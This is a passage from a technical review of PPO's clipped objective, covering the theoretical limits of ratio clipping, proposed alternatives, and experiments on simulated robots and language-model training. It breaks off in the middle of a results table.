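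Wang and colleagues prove this more generally. With three or more actions, the KL divergence between the old and new policies in a state can be infinite while the sampled action's ratio stays within the clipping interval. They show this by keeping that ratio in range and lowering the probability of another action to zero, as the policy (0.4, 0.6, 0) does. For continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, the new distribution can become arbitrarily narrow while its mean shifts to keep the density at the sampled action unchanged, so the KL divergence again has no upper limit.

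An infinite KL divergence is not necessarily a serious problem, because the TRPO theorem rests on TV distance, which never exceeds 1. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) proves that limiting the ratios of all actions in all states limits the TV distance. TV distance is half the average of |r − 1|, so if every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the TV distance would be at most 0.1 in any state. Limiting only the sampled action's ratio constrains the TV distance much less. For example, with 1,000 equally likely actions, the sampled action's probability can rise from 0.001 to 0.0012, a ratio of 1.2, while all the remaining probability moves to one other action, which makes the TV distance 0.998.

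At γ = 0.99, the TRPO guarantee requires a total variation distance below about 0.005, so even a distance of 0.1 is about twenty times too large.

### Ratios that move after their gradient is gone

Clipping does not keep even the sampled ratios within the clipping range. Once a ratio passes the limit in the favoured direction, that sample's term has zero gradient, but gradients from other samples still change the shared weights and can move the ratio further past the limit.

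Suppose a network has a single weight, which controls its policy in two states, X and Y. In each state, the favoured action has a positive advantage and starts with a probability of 0.5. As the weight rises, the odds of the favoured action in X are always the cube of those in Y. The probability ratio in X reaches the clipping limit of 1.2 first, and that sample loses its gradient. The sample in Y still has a gradient, so the weight rises until the probability in Y is 0.6 and its ratio is also 1.2. The odds are then 1.5 in Y and 3.375 in X, which gives the favoured action in X a probability of 0.77 and a ratio of 1.54.

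A clipped sample's ratio can still move further outside the clipping range. Wang and colleagues proved that a small enough step causes this if the gradient of the whole objective points in a direction that would raise the sample's unclipped product rA. The condition held for 25 to 45 per cent of the samples they checked, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum add to the effect, because they keep moving in the direction of earlier gradients after the current gradient has vanished.

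The clipped term does not pull the ratio back once it leaves the clipping range. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024) therefore say in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* that the clipped objective defines no formal trust region. Its gradient is nonzero only within a certain region, and the policy can step arbitrarily far outside that region and be unable to return on that batch.

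Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step, since every ratio is 1 there. A single step with too high a learning rate can leave the interval before any clipping occurs. For the same reason, if training takes only one step per batch, the clipped and unclipped methods are identical. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, had to reuse batches or split them into smaller ones before they could compare clipping with an alternative. (This assumes that the software computes the same probabilities when it generates the text and when it trains on it.)

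### Rare tokens and common tokens

A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given point. Qi and colleagues argue that a limit on the ratio is badly suited to this. They compare two changes:

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Outside 0.8 to 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | yes |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.19 | no |

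Clipping removes the gradient from the first token if its advantage is positive, but keeps the gradient on the second token if its advantage is negative, even though the second change moves 19 times as much probability. After that change, almost a fifth of the answers that reach this point continue differently, so the model visits different states for the rest of the text.

Qi and colleagues explain that PPO in effect estimates the TV distance, the average of half |r − 1|, from a single action. For the rare token, the estimate is 49.5, although a TV distance cannot exceed 1. The average is still correct because the old policy samples that token only once in 10,000 times, but PPO decides whether to clip each sample before any averaging.

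High ratios do increase sampling noise. Raising one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 increases the second moment of the ratio from 1 to about 2, which halves the effective sample size. But the drop from 0.99 to 0.80 is worse by this measure too, because the lost 0.19 has to go to tokens that previously shared a probability of 0.01, and this raises the second moment to at least 4.65. Clipping would affect those tokens' high ratios only when one of them appeared in the batch, which happens on average once in a hundred samples.

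### What the proofs in favour of clipping assume

Some theorems also show that clipped updates improve the policy. *Mirror Learning* (Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster, 2022) studies updates that maximise the surrogate minus a penalty called the drift. For each state, the drift must never be negative, and its value and slope must both be zero at the old policy. A hard constraint may also keep the update within a neighbourhood of the old policy.

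PPO fits this description if we write the clipped surrogate as the unclipped one minus whatever clipping takes away:

$$\text{drift in state } s = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\max\big(0,\ (r - \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon))\,A\big)\Big]$$

The amount that clipping subtracts from the surrogate is never negative. It is zero when every probability ratio is inside the clipping interval, so its slope at the old policy is also zero. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) lists PPO as a valid instance of mirror learning.

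The proof of improvement then follows the argument for policy iteration, again assuming that the optimiser can choose the policy separately in each state. At the exact maximum, the expected advantage minus the drift is at least zero in every state. Since the drift is never negative, the expected advantage is also at least zero, so the return cannot fall.

The one-parameter go/stop agent does not contradict this theorem, because it cannot change its behaviour at one point without changing it at the other. With a separate parameter for each point, both starting at 0.1, the clipped surrogate is highest when the agent goes with probability at least 0.28 at the first point and always stops at the second, which raises the return from 0.09 to at least 0.28. The three-action example does not contradict the theorem either, because the theorem averages over every state and action with exact advantages,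 while the example's batch contained only one of the three actions.

The theorem of Kuba and colleagues cannot explain why clipping helps, although they conclude that the success of methods like PPO is "a direct consequence of their theoretical properties". The theorem holds for any clipping width, and it allows a drift of zero, which gives the unclipped surrogate. The unclipped surrogate therefore has the same guarantee under the theorem's assumptions, but it did far worse in the PPO paper's experiments. The benefit of clipping must come from conditions that the theorem excludes, such as shared weights, noisy advantages and small batches.

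*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) assumes less complete data. It starts from the fact that the clipped objective has the same gradient as the hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers. With the hinge loss, a classifier stops learning from an example once it classifies it correctly by a set margin. In PPO, the label is the sign of the advantage, the margin is ε, and each sample's weight is the size of its advantage.

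When each state has its own separate policy, repeated updates provably converge to the best possible policy with probability one. The proof requires exact advantages, batches in which no state appears twice, and infinitely many visits to every action in every state. It also requires the optimiser to be entropic mirror descent, which multiplies the sampled action's probability by a factor and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

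The rescaling rules out the harmful update in the three-action example, because the unsampled actions keep their relative proportions. If the sampled action goes from probability p to q, the new expected advantage in that state is

$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}\,A.$$

This is positive whenever the action's probability has moved in the direction of its advantage. With three actions and a rise from 1/3 to 0.4, it is (0.4 − 1/3)/(2/3) × 1 = 0.1, which is the true gain of the policy (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). One sample per state is enough as long as its advantage is correct and the update does not change the other actions' probabilities relative to each other.

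Huang and colleagues also prove that, for wide two-layer networks, the best policy found in T rounds is within a distance of order 1/√T of the optimum. Their algorithm computes an improved target policy with mirror descent and then fits the network to it by regression, instead of following the gradient of the clipped surrogate directly. They assume that the network can represent the action values of any policy. No such result could hold for a go/stop agent that cannot tell its two points apart, because its best possible return is 0.25 and the optimum is 1. The guarantee also covers only the best policy so far, so individual updates can still lower the return.

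In this result, the clipping width changes only a constant factor in the rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that clipping also works because a well-trained network usually gets an advantage's sign wrong only when the advantage is close to zero, where the sample has little weight. This would not help the driver who had two lucky evenings in the side street, because her wrong estimate of +8 would have a large weight.

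### Repairs and what each one limits

Wang and colleagues propose to reverse the gradient outside the interval instead of setting it to zero, which they call rollback. For a positive advantage and a ratio above 1 + ε, the sample's term becomes

$$\big(-\alpha r + (1+\alpha)(1+\varepsilon)\big)A,$$

which falls as r rises further, at a rate set by α. This gives the optimiser a reason to bring the ratio back. Other samples can still outweigh it at any finite α, and the proof that all ratios stay inside the interval needs α to be infinite and the objective to cover every state and action. With a single sample of three actions, (0.4, 0.6, 0) remains one of the highest-scoring policies, because its sampled ratio does not exceed 1.2.

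The second proposal in "Truly Proximal Policy Optimization" removes a sample's gradient when the KL divergence in its state exceeds a limit and the sample's own term has improved. This check covers all the actions in the state, so it detects the move to (0.4, 0.6, 0). Removing the gradient does not pull the policy back, so the paper adds a penalty on KL divergence beyond the limit and calls the combined method Truly PPO. It proves that the method cannot lower the return, but only for a version that uses the largest KL divergence over all states and TRPO's penalty coefficient, which in practice permits only tiny steps.

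The PPO paper had already tested a KL penalty that applies everywhere. After each update, the algorithm doubles the penalty's coefficient if the divergence was more than 1.5 times its target, and halves it if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. The new coefficient affects only the next update, so a policy that moved too far still collects the next batch.

Sun and colleagues drop clipping. Their method, Early Stopping Policy Optimization, maximises the unclipped surrogate, computes the average of |r − 1| after each pass over the batch, and stops training on that batch if the average exceeds a threshold. Using the average is an advantage over clipping because, over many samples, it approaches twice the average TV distance, whereas a single |r − 1| can be far off. The policy can still overshoot the threshold within one pass, and a low average can hide a large change in a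 few states.

They support the method with a new lower bound on the true gain:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[rA] \;-\; \frac{\gamma A_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\,|r-1|\Big)$$

Like the second bound of Qi and colleagues, this bound cannot guarantee an improvement at the usual discount factors. As the step gets smaller, the penalty shrinks only in proportion to the surrogate's gain, and at γ = 0.99 it is at least 99 times as large. Sun and colleagues use a fixed threshold instead of the theoretical coefficient, which they say would make the steps too small. In fact, with that coefficient it would be best to leave the policy unchanged.

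DPPO, by Qi and colleagues, keeps PPO's rule that a sample can lose its gradient only if its probability has moved in the direction its advantage favours, but replaces the ratio with an estimate of the distance between the two policies. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability. With this estimate, a threshold between 0.0099 and 0.19 would allow the change in the rare token and block the change in the common one. A second estimate also tracks the K most likely tokens and treats the rest as one group. Merging tokens can only hide differences, so neither estimate exceeds the true distance. For the move to (0.4, 0.6, 0), the simplest estimate is only 0.067.

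Çağatan and colleagues replace clipping with a quadratic penalty, which they take from an earlier method called Simple Policy Optimization:

$$rA - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(r-1)^2$$

Each sample's term is highest at r = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at r = 1 − ε for a negative one, and the pull back towards this point grows with the distance from it. The maximum gain per sample is ε|A|/2, half of what clipping allows. But the penalty depends only on the sampled ratio, so (0.4, 0.6, 0) again reaches the maximum gain, which is now 0.1.

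The table shows what each method measures for that policy, given one sample of the first action. The true TV distance is 0.333.

| Method | What it checks | Value for (0.4, 0.6, 0) | Effect beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | sampled ratio | 1.2 | no gradient |
| Rollback | sampled ratio | 1.2 | gradient reverses |
| KL-triggered clipping | KL divergence in the state | infinite | no gradient |
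| Truly PPO | KL divergence in the state | infinite | penalty on the divergence |
| Early stopping | average of \|r − 1\| in the batch | 0.2 | training on the batch stops |
| DPPO, simple | change in the sampled probability | 0.067 | no gradient |
| DPPO, K = 3 or more | TV distance over the likeliest actions | 0.333 | no gradient |
| Quadratic penalty | sampled ratio | 1.2 | gradient reverses |

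Cai and colleagues arrange several of these rules in a grid, with the measure of distance on one side and the way of estimating it from a sample on the other. Each combination gives a range of permitted ratios. PPO's range is the same for every token. The other rules below let it depend on the token's old probability, so that rare tokens can change by a larger factor. With the thresholds that Cai and colleagues derive from PPO's lower limit of 0.8, the ranges work out as follows:

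| Rule | Highest new probability for a token at 0.0001 | Lowest new probability for a token at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00012 | 0.792 |
| DPPO, simple | 0.2001 | 0.790 |
| RIPO, an earlier method from the same group | 0.0021 | 0.791 |
| KL divergence, weighted by the old probability | no effective limit | 0.790 |

At these settings, the new rules let the probabilities of rare tokens change more than PPO does, but they restrict common tokens no more than PPO does. All four would permit the drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.80 that Qi and colleagues use to show the danger of ratio clipping, though a lower threshold would block it.

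Letting the probabilities of rare tokens change more also loosens the cap on the surrogate's gain. Under the simple DPPO rule with a threshold of 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.0001 to 0.2001, a ratio of 2,001. A single sample of that token that happens to have a positive advantage could then raise the surrogate's sum by 2,000 times that advantage, compared with 0.2 times under PPO. Cai and colleagues also limit every ratio to between 0.5 and 10 in their experiments, which reduces the 2,000 to 9.

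## Experiments in simulated control

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues tested directly for illusory improvements in real training runs. They trained agents with TRPO and PPO, paused at several points and computed the next update. They then moved the policy along that update and plotted the surrogate and the true reward along the way.

The agents controlled simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to compare reinforcement learning methods. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and Humanoid has a whole body. For Humanoid, the agent sets 17 action values at every time step. In each task, the agent earns reward mainly by moving forward without falling over. The policy networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

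### Surrogate and true reward along the same update

Each plot is a surface over two directions. The first is the update, scaled so that one unit is the full step the algorithm would take, and the second is a random direction for comparison. Ilyas and colleagues computed the update and the surrogate from about 2,000 time steps, as in ordinary training, and the true reward from a million state-action pairs at every point.

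Early in training, the surrogate and true reward surfaces roughly agree, so a step that raises the surrogate also raises the true reward. Later, the surrogate predicts changes in the true reward much less reliably. Ilyas and colleagues often found directions in which the surrogate rose while the true reward fell.

The rewards in an ordinary batch would not have revealed this mismatch between the surrogate and the true reward. Ilyas and colleagues found that the estimated reward surface was fairly smooth when they used many runs per point, but with only a few runs it was so jagged that they could not tell good policies from bad ones.

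When the test was repeated with several orders of magnitude more data per update, the surrogate matched the true reward much more closely for TRPO, but PPO's updates still consistently led towards lower true reward.

### How noisy the gradients were

In the same experiments, Ilyas and colleagues measured sampling noise directly. They froze a policy, collected ten separate batches with it, and computed a gradient from each. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, to compare these gradients with one another and with a "true" gradient. For Humanoid, they estimated the "true" gradient from ten million state-action pairs.

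At the usual batch size, the gradient estimates agreed poorly with one another and with the true gradient. Agreement was worse on harder tasks and later in training, and in some cases the correlation with the true gradient was zero or negative. The agents still kept improving, and their rewards were far below the maximum.

The similarity between two batch gradients has a simple meaning for the surrogate. Let g be the true gradient and ĝ an unbiased estimate from one batch. The dot product of two independent estimates averages |g|², and the squared length of each averages |g|² plus the variance. The earlier calculation for a small gradient step gave the same two quantities for the true and the claimed gain, so

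$$\text{similarity of two estimates} \;\approx\; \frac{|g|^2}{|g|^2 + \text{variance of } \hat g} \;\approx\; \frac{\text{average true gain}}{\text{average claimed gain}}.$$

If the similarity is 0.1, the improvement in the surrogate is on average about ten times the true gain. A hundred times as much independent data would cut the variance to a hundredth, raise the similarity to 0.92 and reduce the overestimate to 9 per cent. This calculation is for a short step along the plain gradient. TRPO and PPO transform the gradient before taking a step, but Ilyas and colleagues found that the resulting steps were similarly noisy.

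The noise may get worse partly because each batch contains fewer separate runs as the agent improves. A batch of 2,048 steps contains about 40 runs if the robot falls over after 50 steps, but only about two if it stays upright for 1,000. Steps from the same run resemble one another, so two long runs give much less independent information than 40 short ones.

The critic was also inaccurate. On Walker2d, its predictions for new data differed from the true values by about 50 per cent, although it fitted its own training targets well. Those targets depend partly on the critic's earlier predictions, so it can fit them without learning the true values. When Ilyas and colleagues replaced the critic with a value function fitted to five million state-action pairs, the gradients became much less noisy. Even the inaccurate critic was useful, because agents trained without any baseline earned almost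 ten times less reward.

### What the difference between TRPO and PPO may mean

More data reduces sampling noise, but the surrogate still ignores changes in which states the policy visits. With TRPO, the mismatch between the surrogate and the true return shrank with more data, which suggests that it came mainly from noise. The mismatch that remained with PPO points to a systematic error. PPO may have changed the policy too much in some states, since clipping does not prevent this. Critic errors can also remain with a larger batch, but TRPO used a critic too, so these errors alone do not explain the difference.

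The comparison has two weaknesses. The larger samples changed the update as well as the surrogate, so the plots with more data show different updates from those that ordinary training would have made. Ilyas and colleagues also normalised the rewards and cut them off at −10 and 10 for PPO, but not for TRPO. Cutting off extreme rewards can change which policy is better, unlike dividing every reward by the same number. Part of PPO's mismatch may therefore come from the difference between the original reward and the altered one that PPO was maximising.

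The plots cover only a few points in training and one update direction at each point, so they do not show what share of all updates produced an illusory improvement. That share must have been below 100 per cent, because the true gains of successive updates add up to the agent's total improvement, and these agents did improve.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat this test on control tasks, although one may exist. *FERPO* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares the same two quantities, the actual change in return and the gain that the surrogate predicts, for a return that includes a bonus for randomness in the policy. It derives a condition under which the return is guaranteed to improve. The derivation assumes an exact critic, so it does not cover the critic errors that Ilyas and colleagues measured.

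### How far the ratios moved

If PPO's remaining error comes from policies that move too far, the probability ratios should often leave the clipping interval. Wang and colleagues measured these ratios on six MuJoCo tasks with ten random seeds each. Training lasted one million time steps, or 20 million for Humanoid. The clipping width was 0.2, so the interval's upper limit was 1.2.

On Hopper, Reacher and Walker2d, more than 30 per cent of the sampled ratios were outside the interval at the end of an update. The largest ratio in a batch exceeded 4 on all of the tasks or on almost all of them (the paper states both). The largest KL divergence across the sampled states also grew during training.

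These ratios need not mean that the policy as a whole changed drastically. Suppose a policy draws a single continuous action from a normal distribution, and an update shifts the mean by 0.2 standard deviations. About 31 per cent of the ratios then fall outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2, but the TV distance is only 0.08 and the KL divergence 0.02. A ratio of 4 takes a larger shift. If the mean moves by half a standard deviation, that ratio occurs for actions about three standard deviations from the old mean, and the KL divergence is 0.125.

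Wang and colleagues also compared PPO with the repairs from the previous section. The scores below are average rewards over the last 40 per cent of training episodes. "KL penalty" is the version of PPO from the original paper that adjusts its penalty after each update.

| Task | PPO | PPO with rollback | Truly PPO | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 7,344 | 6,857 | 3,612 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,600 | 4,618 | 5,159 | 4,868 |
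| Walker2d | 3,276 | 3,850 | 4,085 | 3,524 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,014 | 3,264 | 3,019 |
| Swimmer | 100.1 | 116.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −7.8 | −6.4 | −6.8 |

Truly PPO scored 25 per cent higher than PPO on Walker2d and 15 per cent higher on Hopper, but 6 per cent lower on Swimmer. It also learned faster on the first two. On Walker2d, for example, it reached a score of 3,000 after 244,000 time steps, while PPO needed 454,000.

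Wang and colleagues conclude that performance generally improves as a method restricts the policy more tightly. The table only partly supports this. Rollback kept the ratios closer to the interval than clipping did, but it had the worst score on Reacher. On six Atari video games, it did not significantly improve on PPO.

These experiments did not measure how much each update changed the true return. PPO trained successfully on tasks where almost a third of its ratios were out of range, so an out-of-range ratio is weak evidence that a particular update failed to improve the true return.

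### The dispute over what keeps PPO stable

Wang and colleagues then tested one version of PPO that widened the clipping range from 0.2 to 0.6 and another that removed clipping. Both failed on all the tasks, and their rewards fluctuated dramatically during training. Their ratios and KL divergences were much larger than standard PPO's, and the largest KL divergence in the 0.6 version could reach 40. Wang and colleagues took this as proof that clipping is indispensable. They were disputing the 2018 work of Ilyas and colleagues, which they understood to credit PPO's success to optimisation tricks instead of clipping.

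One of these tests may have changed more than the clipping. Wang and colleagues say that PPO without clipping becomes A2C, an older policy-gradient method. But A2C, as Döring and colleagues describe it, normally makes a single update per batch, while PPO makes many. The version with a width of 0.6 does not have this problem.

Several of the same researchers later ran a larger experiment on the same question. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues examined the standard PPO software and found nine features that the PPO paper mentions briefly or not at all. For example, the software rescales rewards and observations, initialises the network's weights in a particular way, and lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks.

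They first tested four of these features in all 16 combinations, on Humanoid and Walker2d, with five seeds and a range of learning rates. The highest rewards required reward scaling, the special initialisation and the falling learning rate. They then ran PPO and TRPO with and without the extra features, and added a version of PPO with no clipping. Each average below comes from at least 80 agents:

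| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the features | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with no clipping, features chosen by search | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Adding the software features raised PPO's score by 17 to 20 per cent. Switching from TRPO to PPO mattered less in most comparisons, and when both had the features, TRPO scored higher on Humanoid. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO comes from the features. The evidence is less clear on Walker2d, where PPO scored 242 points more than TRPO when both had the features, almost as much as the 259 points that TRPO gained from adding them.

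PPO without clipping scored higher on all three tasks than PPO with clipping but none of the features. Compared with PPO that had both, it scored slightly higher on Humanoid, 6 per cent lower on Hopper and 13 per cent lower on Walker2d. The confidence intervals overlap for Humanoid and Hopper but not for Walker2d, so Engstrom and colleagues' phrase "often matches" is fair only for the first two.

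The two groups seem to have removed clipping under different conditions. Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings for the version with no clipping, and the best learning rates were much lower than PPO's:

| Task | PPO's learning rate | Learning rate with no clipping | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.0004 | 0.0000725 | 5.5 times |
| Hopper | 0.0003 | 0.00006 | 5 times |
| Humanoid | 0.00015 | 0.00002 | 7.5 times |

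Their version with no clipping also capped the length of the gradient, unlike their PPO runs. Wang and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.0003 for their MuJoCo tasks. If they kept that rate when they weakened the clipping, both results make sense. Without clipping, the policy moves too far at PPO's usual learning rate, but a much lower rate keeps the steps short enough. Neither result shows that the unclipped surrogate is safe to maximise without any restraint.

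Testing this explanation would require running PPO with and without clipping at both learning rates. Comparing each update's gain in the surrogate with its gain in true return would also show whether illusory improvements caused the failures. Both groups compared final scores, which can be low for other reasons.

Engstrom and colleagues also found that clipping did not keep PPO's ratios within the limit, which the largest ratios consistently exceeded. But the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small compared with the limit of 0.07 that they set for TRPO. This is compatible with the growing KL divergences that Wang and colleagues reported, because those were the largest in any sampled state rather than averages. With the software features, the KL divergence peaked halfway through training and then fell, whereas it kept rising without them.

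Their Humanoid agents scored only about 800, while Wang and colleagues' agents scored 6,621 after 20 million time steps. Ilyas and colleagues found that the surrogate became less reliable as training progressed, so clipping may matter more for agents that have trained longer.

### Failures in problems with a single decision

MuJoCo tasks combine many possible causes of failure. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) instead built three small problems whose reward depends only on the current action. The state-visit shift cannot affect these problems, so they isolate other weaknesses of clipped PPO.

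In the first experiment, the action is a single number. Actions between −1 and −0.8 can earn a high reward, with a peak near −0.9. The reward for all other actions is random noise. The policy is a normal distribution, which PPO moves to the peak and narrows. After about ten rounds, however, the policy drifts away from the peak and the reward drops.

This happens because a single unusual action can cause a large jump in the mean of a normal distribution once the policy is narrow. The gradient with respect to the mean μ is the advantage times (a − μ)/σ², where a is the action and σ the standard deviation. For an action three standard deviations from the mean, this factor is 3/σ, which is 30 when σ is 0.1 and 300 when σ is 0.01. Clipping does not prevent the jump, because it removes the gradient only after the policy has left the clipping interval. The next batch then comes from a narrow policy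 in a region of pure noise, and is unlikely to contain any action near the peak.

A KL penalty fixes this problem because it pulls the policy back before the next batch. Replacing the normal distribution with a Beta distribution, which covers only a bounded interval, also fixes it, because no single action then has as much influence. The plots show the policy and its reward but not the surrogate. Too long a step can lower both the surrogate and the true return, so the drop in reward may have been an optimisation error instead of a case where the surrogate improved and the true return did not.

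The second problem has a fixed list of actions. Half give no reward, half give about 0.5, and one gives 1 on average. With 100 actions, clipped PPO settled on the 0.5 actions in about half of the runs. If the best action starts with a probability of 0.01, a batch of 50 samples misses it 61 per cent of the time. PPO then raises the probability of the 0.5 actions in the batch, which makes the best action less likely to appear in the next batch.

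Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced the failures to 15 per cent. With a KL penalty, all 20 runs found the best action, but with 1,000 actions the penalty succeeded in only about 30 per cent of runs, and clipping succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent.

The third problem has two peaks of reward, a lower one at action +1 and a higher one at action −2. The usual starting policy is a normal distribution centred on 0, which puts more probability near the lower peak, and PPO settles there. A Beta policy that starts out uniform over the allowed actions finds the higher peak.

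In the last two problems, PPO gets stuck even when the surrogate reports real improvements. For example, moving from a uniform policy to the 0.5 actions raises the average reward from about 0.25 to 0.5. But the surrogate gives no information about actions missing from the batch.

Hsu and colleagues explain that the usual MuJoCo tasks hide these failures because their rewards are mostly smooth with a single peak and the software sets sensible limits on the actions. They found that, on MuJoCo, a KL penalty performs about as well as clipping when the policy uses a Beta distribution. Wang and colleagues write that the penalty does not perform as well as clipping, but in their own results it beat clipped PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and fell far behind only on Humanoid.

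### When the network stops telling states apart

Longer training can also weaken clipping by changing the network itself. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four MuJoCo tasks, with five seeds per setting. They counted the independent directions needed to account for 99 per cent of the variation in the last hidden layer's outputs, which are the network's internal description of each state. If this count is low, the network cannot respond differently to many different states.

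This count fell over training in five of the six games and in seven of eight MuJoCo settings (four tasks, each with two types of network unit). In three games and three MuJoCo tasks it collapsed, and the agent's performance collapsed with it. More passes over each batch made the collapse happen sooner, but in long enough runs it happened with every number of passes tested. The collapsed policy gave nearly equal probabilities to all actions, and the same probabilities in every state.

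Around the collapse, many probability ratios fell far below the lower clipping limit. While the network still distinguished states well, the quality of its internal representation was not significantly related to how far the ratios fell below that limit.

Moalla and colleagues use a small calculation to explain how the two are linked. They assume that the last hidden layer has shrunk to a single number, so its values for any two states are multiples of each other. An update for one state then always changes the policy in the other. The earlier network, in which the sample in state Y pushed the ratio in state X past the clipping limit, is an example, with a value for X three times that for Y.

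If the two numbers have opposite signs, raising an action's probability in one state lowers it in the other. Suppose the number for X is minus three times the number for Y, both probabilities start at 0.5, and the action has the same positive advantage in both states. The gradient from X is stronger, so the probability in X rises to 0.6, where clipping stops it. By then the probability in Y has fallen to 0.47, even though the action is also good there.

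As the network loses its ability to distinguish states, the optimiser also becomes less able to raise the surrogate, whose value is close to zero by the end of each update. The collapse therefore differs from an illusory improvement, in which the surrogate would show large gains while the reward fell. In these runs, a shrinking surrogate gain would have been a warning sign.

To test whether changes inside the network contribute to the failure, Moalla and colleagues penalised how much the inputs to the last hidden layer's units change during an update. The penalty reduced the clipping violations and prevented the performance collapse on two Atari games, NameThisGame and Phoenix. Letting the policy and the critic share most of their layers also helped on both games, but it made matters worse on Gravitar, where rewards are rare. On Gravitar, the critic's internal representation collapsed first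 and damaged the policy's through the shared layers.

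## Experiments and training reports on language models

A language model may choose thousands of tokens before it receives a single reward for the whole answer. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if the answer is wrong, training makes all of its tokens less likely, including those in steps that were correct. The surrogate also does not account for how changing one token's probability alters the text that later tokens depend on.

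In language-model training, the policy that generates the text and the policy that the optimiser updates can differ before the first gradient step, even when their weights are identical. This is a further problem that simulated control usually doesn't have.

### Two programs, two sets of probabilities

Large training systems use one program, the inference engine, to generate answers quickly and another to compute gradients. The two do the same calculations in different orders and at different precisions. Li and colleagues trace the differences in their results to rounding. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because it rounds each sum down to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

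As a result, the two programs give the same token different probabilities at identical weights, which is called a training-inference mismatch. The mismatch can be especially large in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, or experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the model selects, and therefore the token's probability.

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), from the developers of the Qwen models, separates this mismatch from staleness, the change in the weights since the model generated the text. Let μ be a probability from the generation program and π one from the training program. The probability ratio is then the product of two parts:

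$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

At the first gradient step, the second part is 1, but the first part may not be. If the generation program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.0015, the ratio is 1.5, and PPO discards the token's gradient if its advantage is positive. Qi and colleagues compared the two programs on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with identical weights. The ratios varied widely for rare tokens, while the TV distances varied much less.

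The mismatch also raises the question of whose return counts. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) distinguishes the training policy from the inference policy and judges improvement by the latter, because that is the policy people will use. The true gain is then

$$J(\mu_{\text{new}}) - J(\mu_{\text{old}}) = \big[J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\mu_{\text{old}})\big] - \big[J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\mu_{\text{new}})\big].$$

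A surrogate with μ_old in the denominator estimates only the first bracket. Suppose the model solves 50 per cent of its problems before an update. After the update, it would solve 53 per cent if the training program generated the answers, but it solves 49 per cent with the generation program. Even a perfect estimate of the first bracket would show a gain of three percentage points, while the true return falls by one. This error would remain with unlimited data and no shift in state visits.

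### Reusing the same answers

Çağatan and colleagues tested staleness by varying the number of passes over each batch. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 7,500 maths problems, with 128 problems per batch and three answers per problem. They trained 80 models in total, half with GRPO and half with the quadratic penalty that replaces clipping.

GRPO became unstable at around eight passes and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The fraction of clipped samples also rose with the number of passes. With the quadratic penalty, the reward rose more slowly at first, but training stayed stable for longer and reached similar accuracy. More passes also mean more gradient steps, so the instability could come from stale data, more training, or both. However, both methods took the same number of steps in each comparison, so the difference between them must come from the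 objective.

Some staleness can be harmless. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO did at least as well when trained on answers from an older policy as when trained on fresh ones. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* recommends keeping staleness moderate, not necessarily zero.

### A test in which every problem is solvable

Qi and colleagues tested the effect of mismatch with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They trained it on 1,460 maths problems it could already solve at least some of the time. A stable algorithm should therefore approach 100 per cent accuracy, and a collapse cannot be due to the problems being too hard.

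In each round, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 problems, and the optimiser then took four gradient steps. Qi and colleagues used a low-precision number format, BFloat16, to make numerical problems easier to see. They multiplied each token's gradient by its probability ratio in every method, but varied the rule for discarding gradients and the cap on the ratio:

| Method | Discards a token's gradient when | Cap on the ratio | Result |
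|---|---|---|---|
| PG-IS | never | none | growing mismatch, collapse |
| CISPO | never | 3 | earlier collapse |
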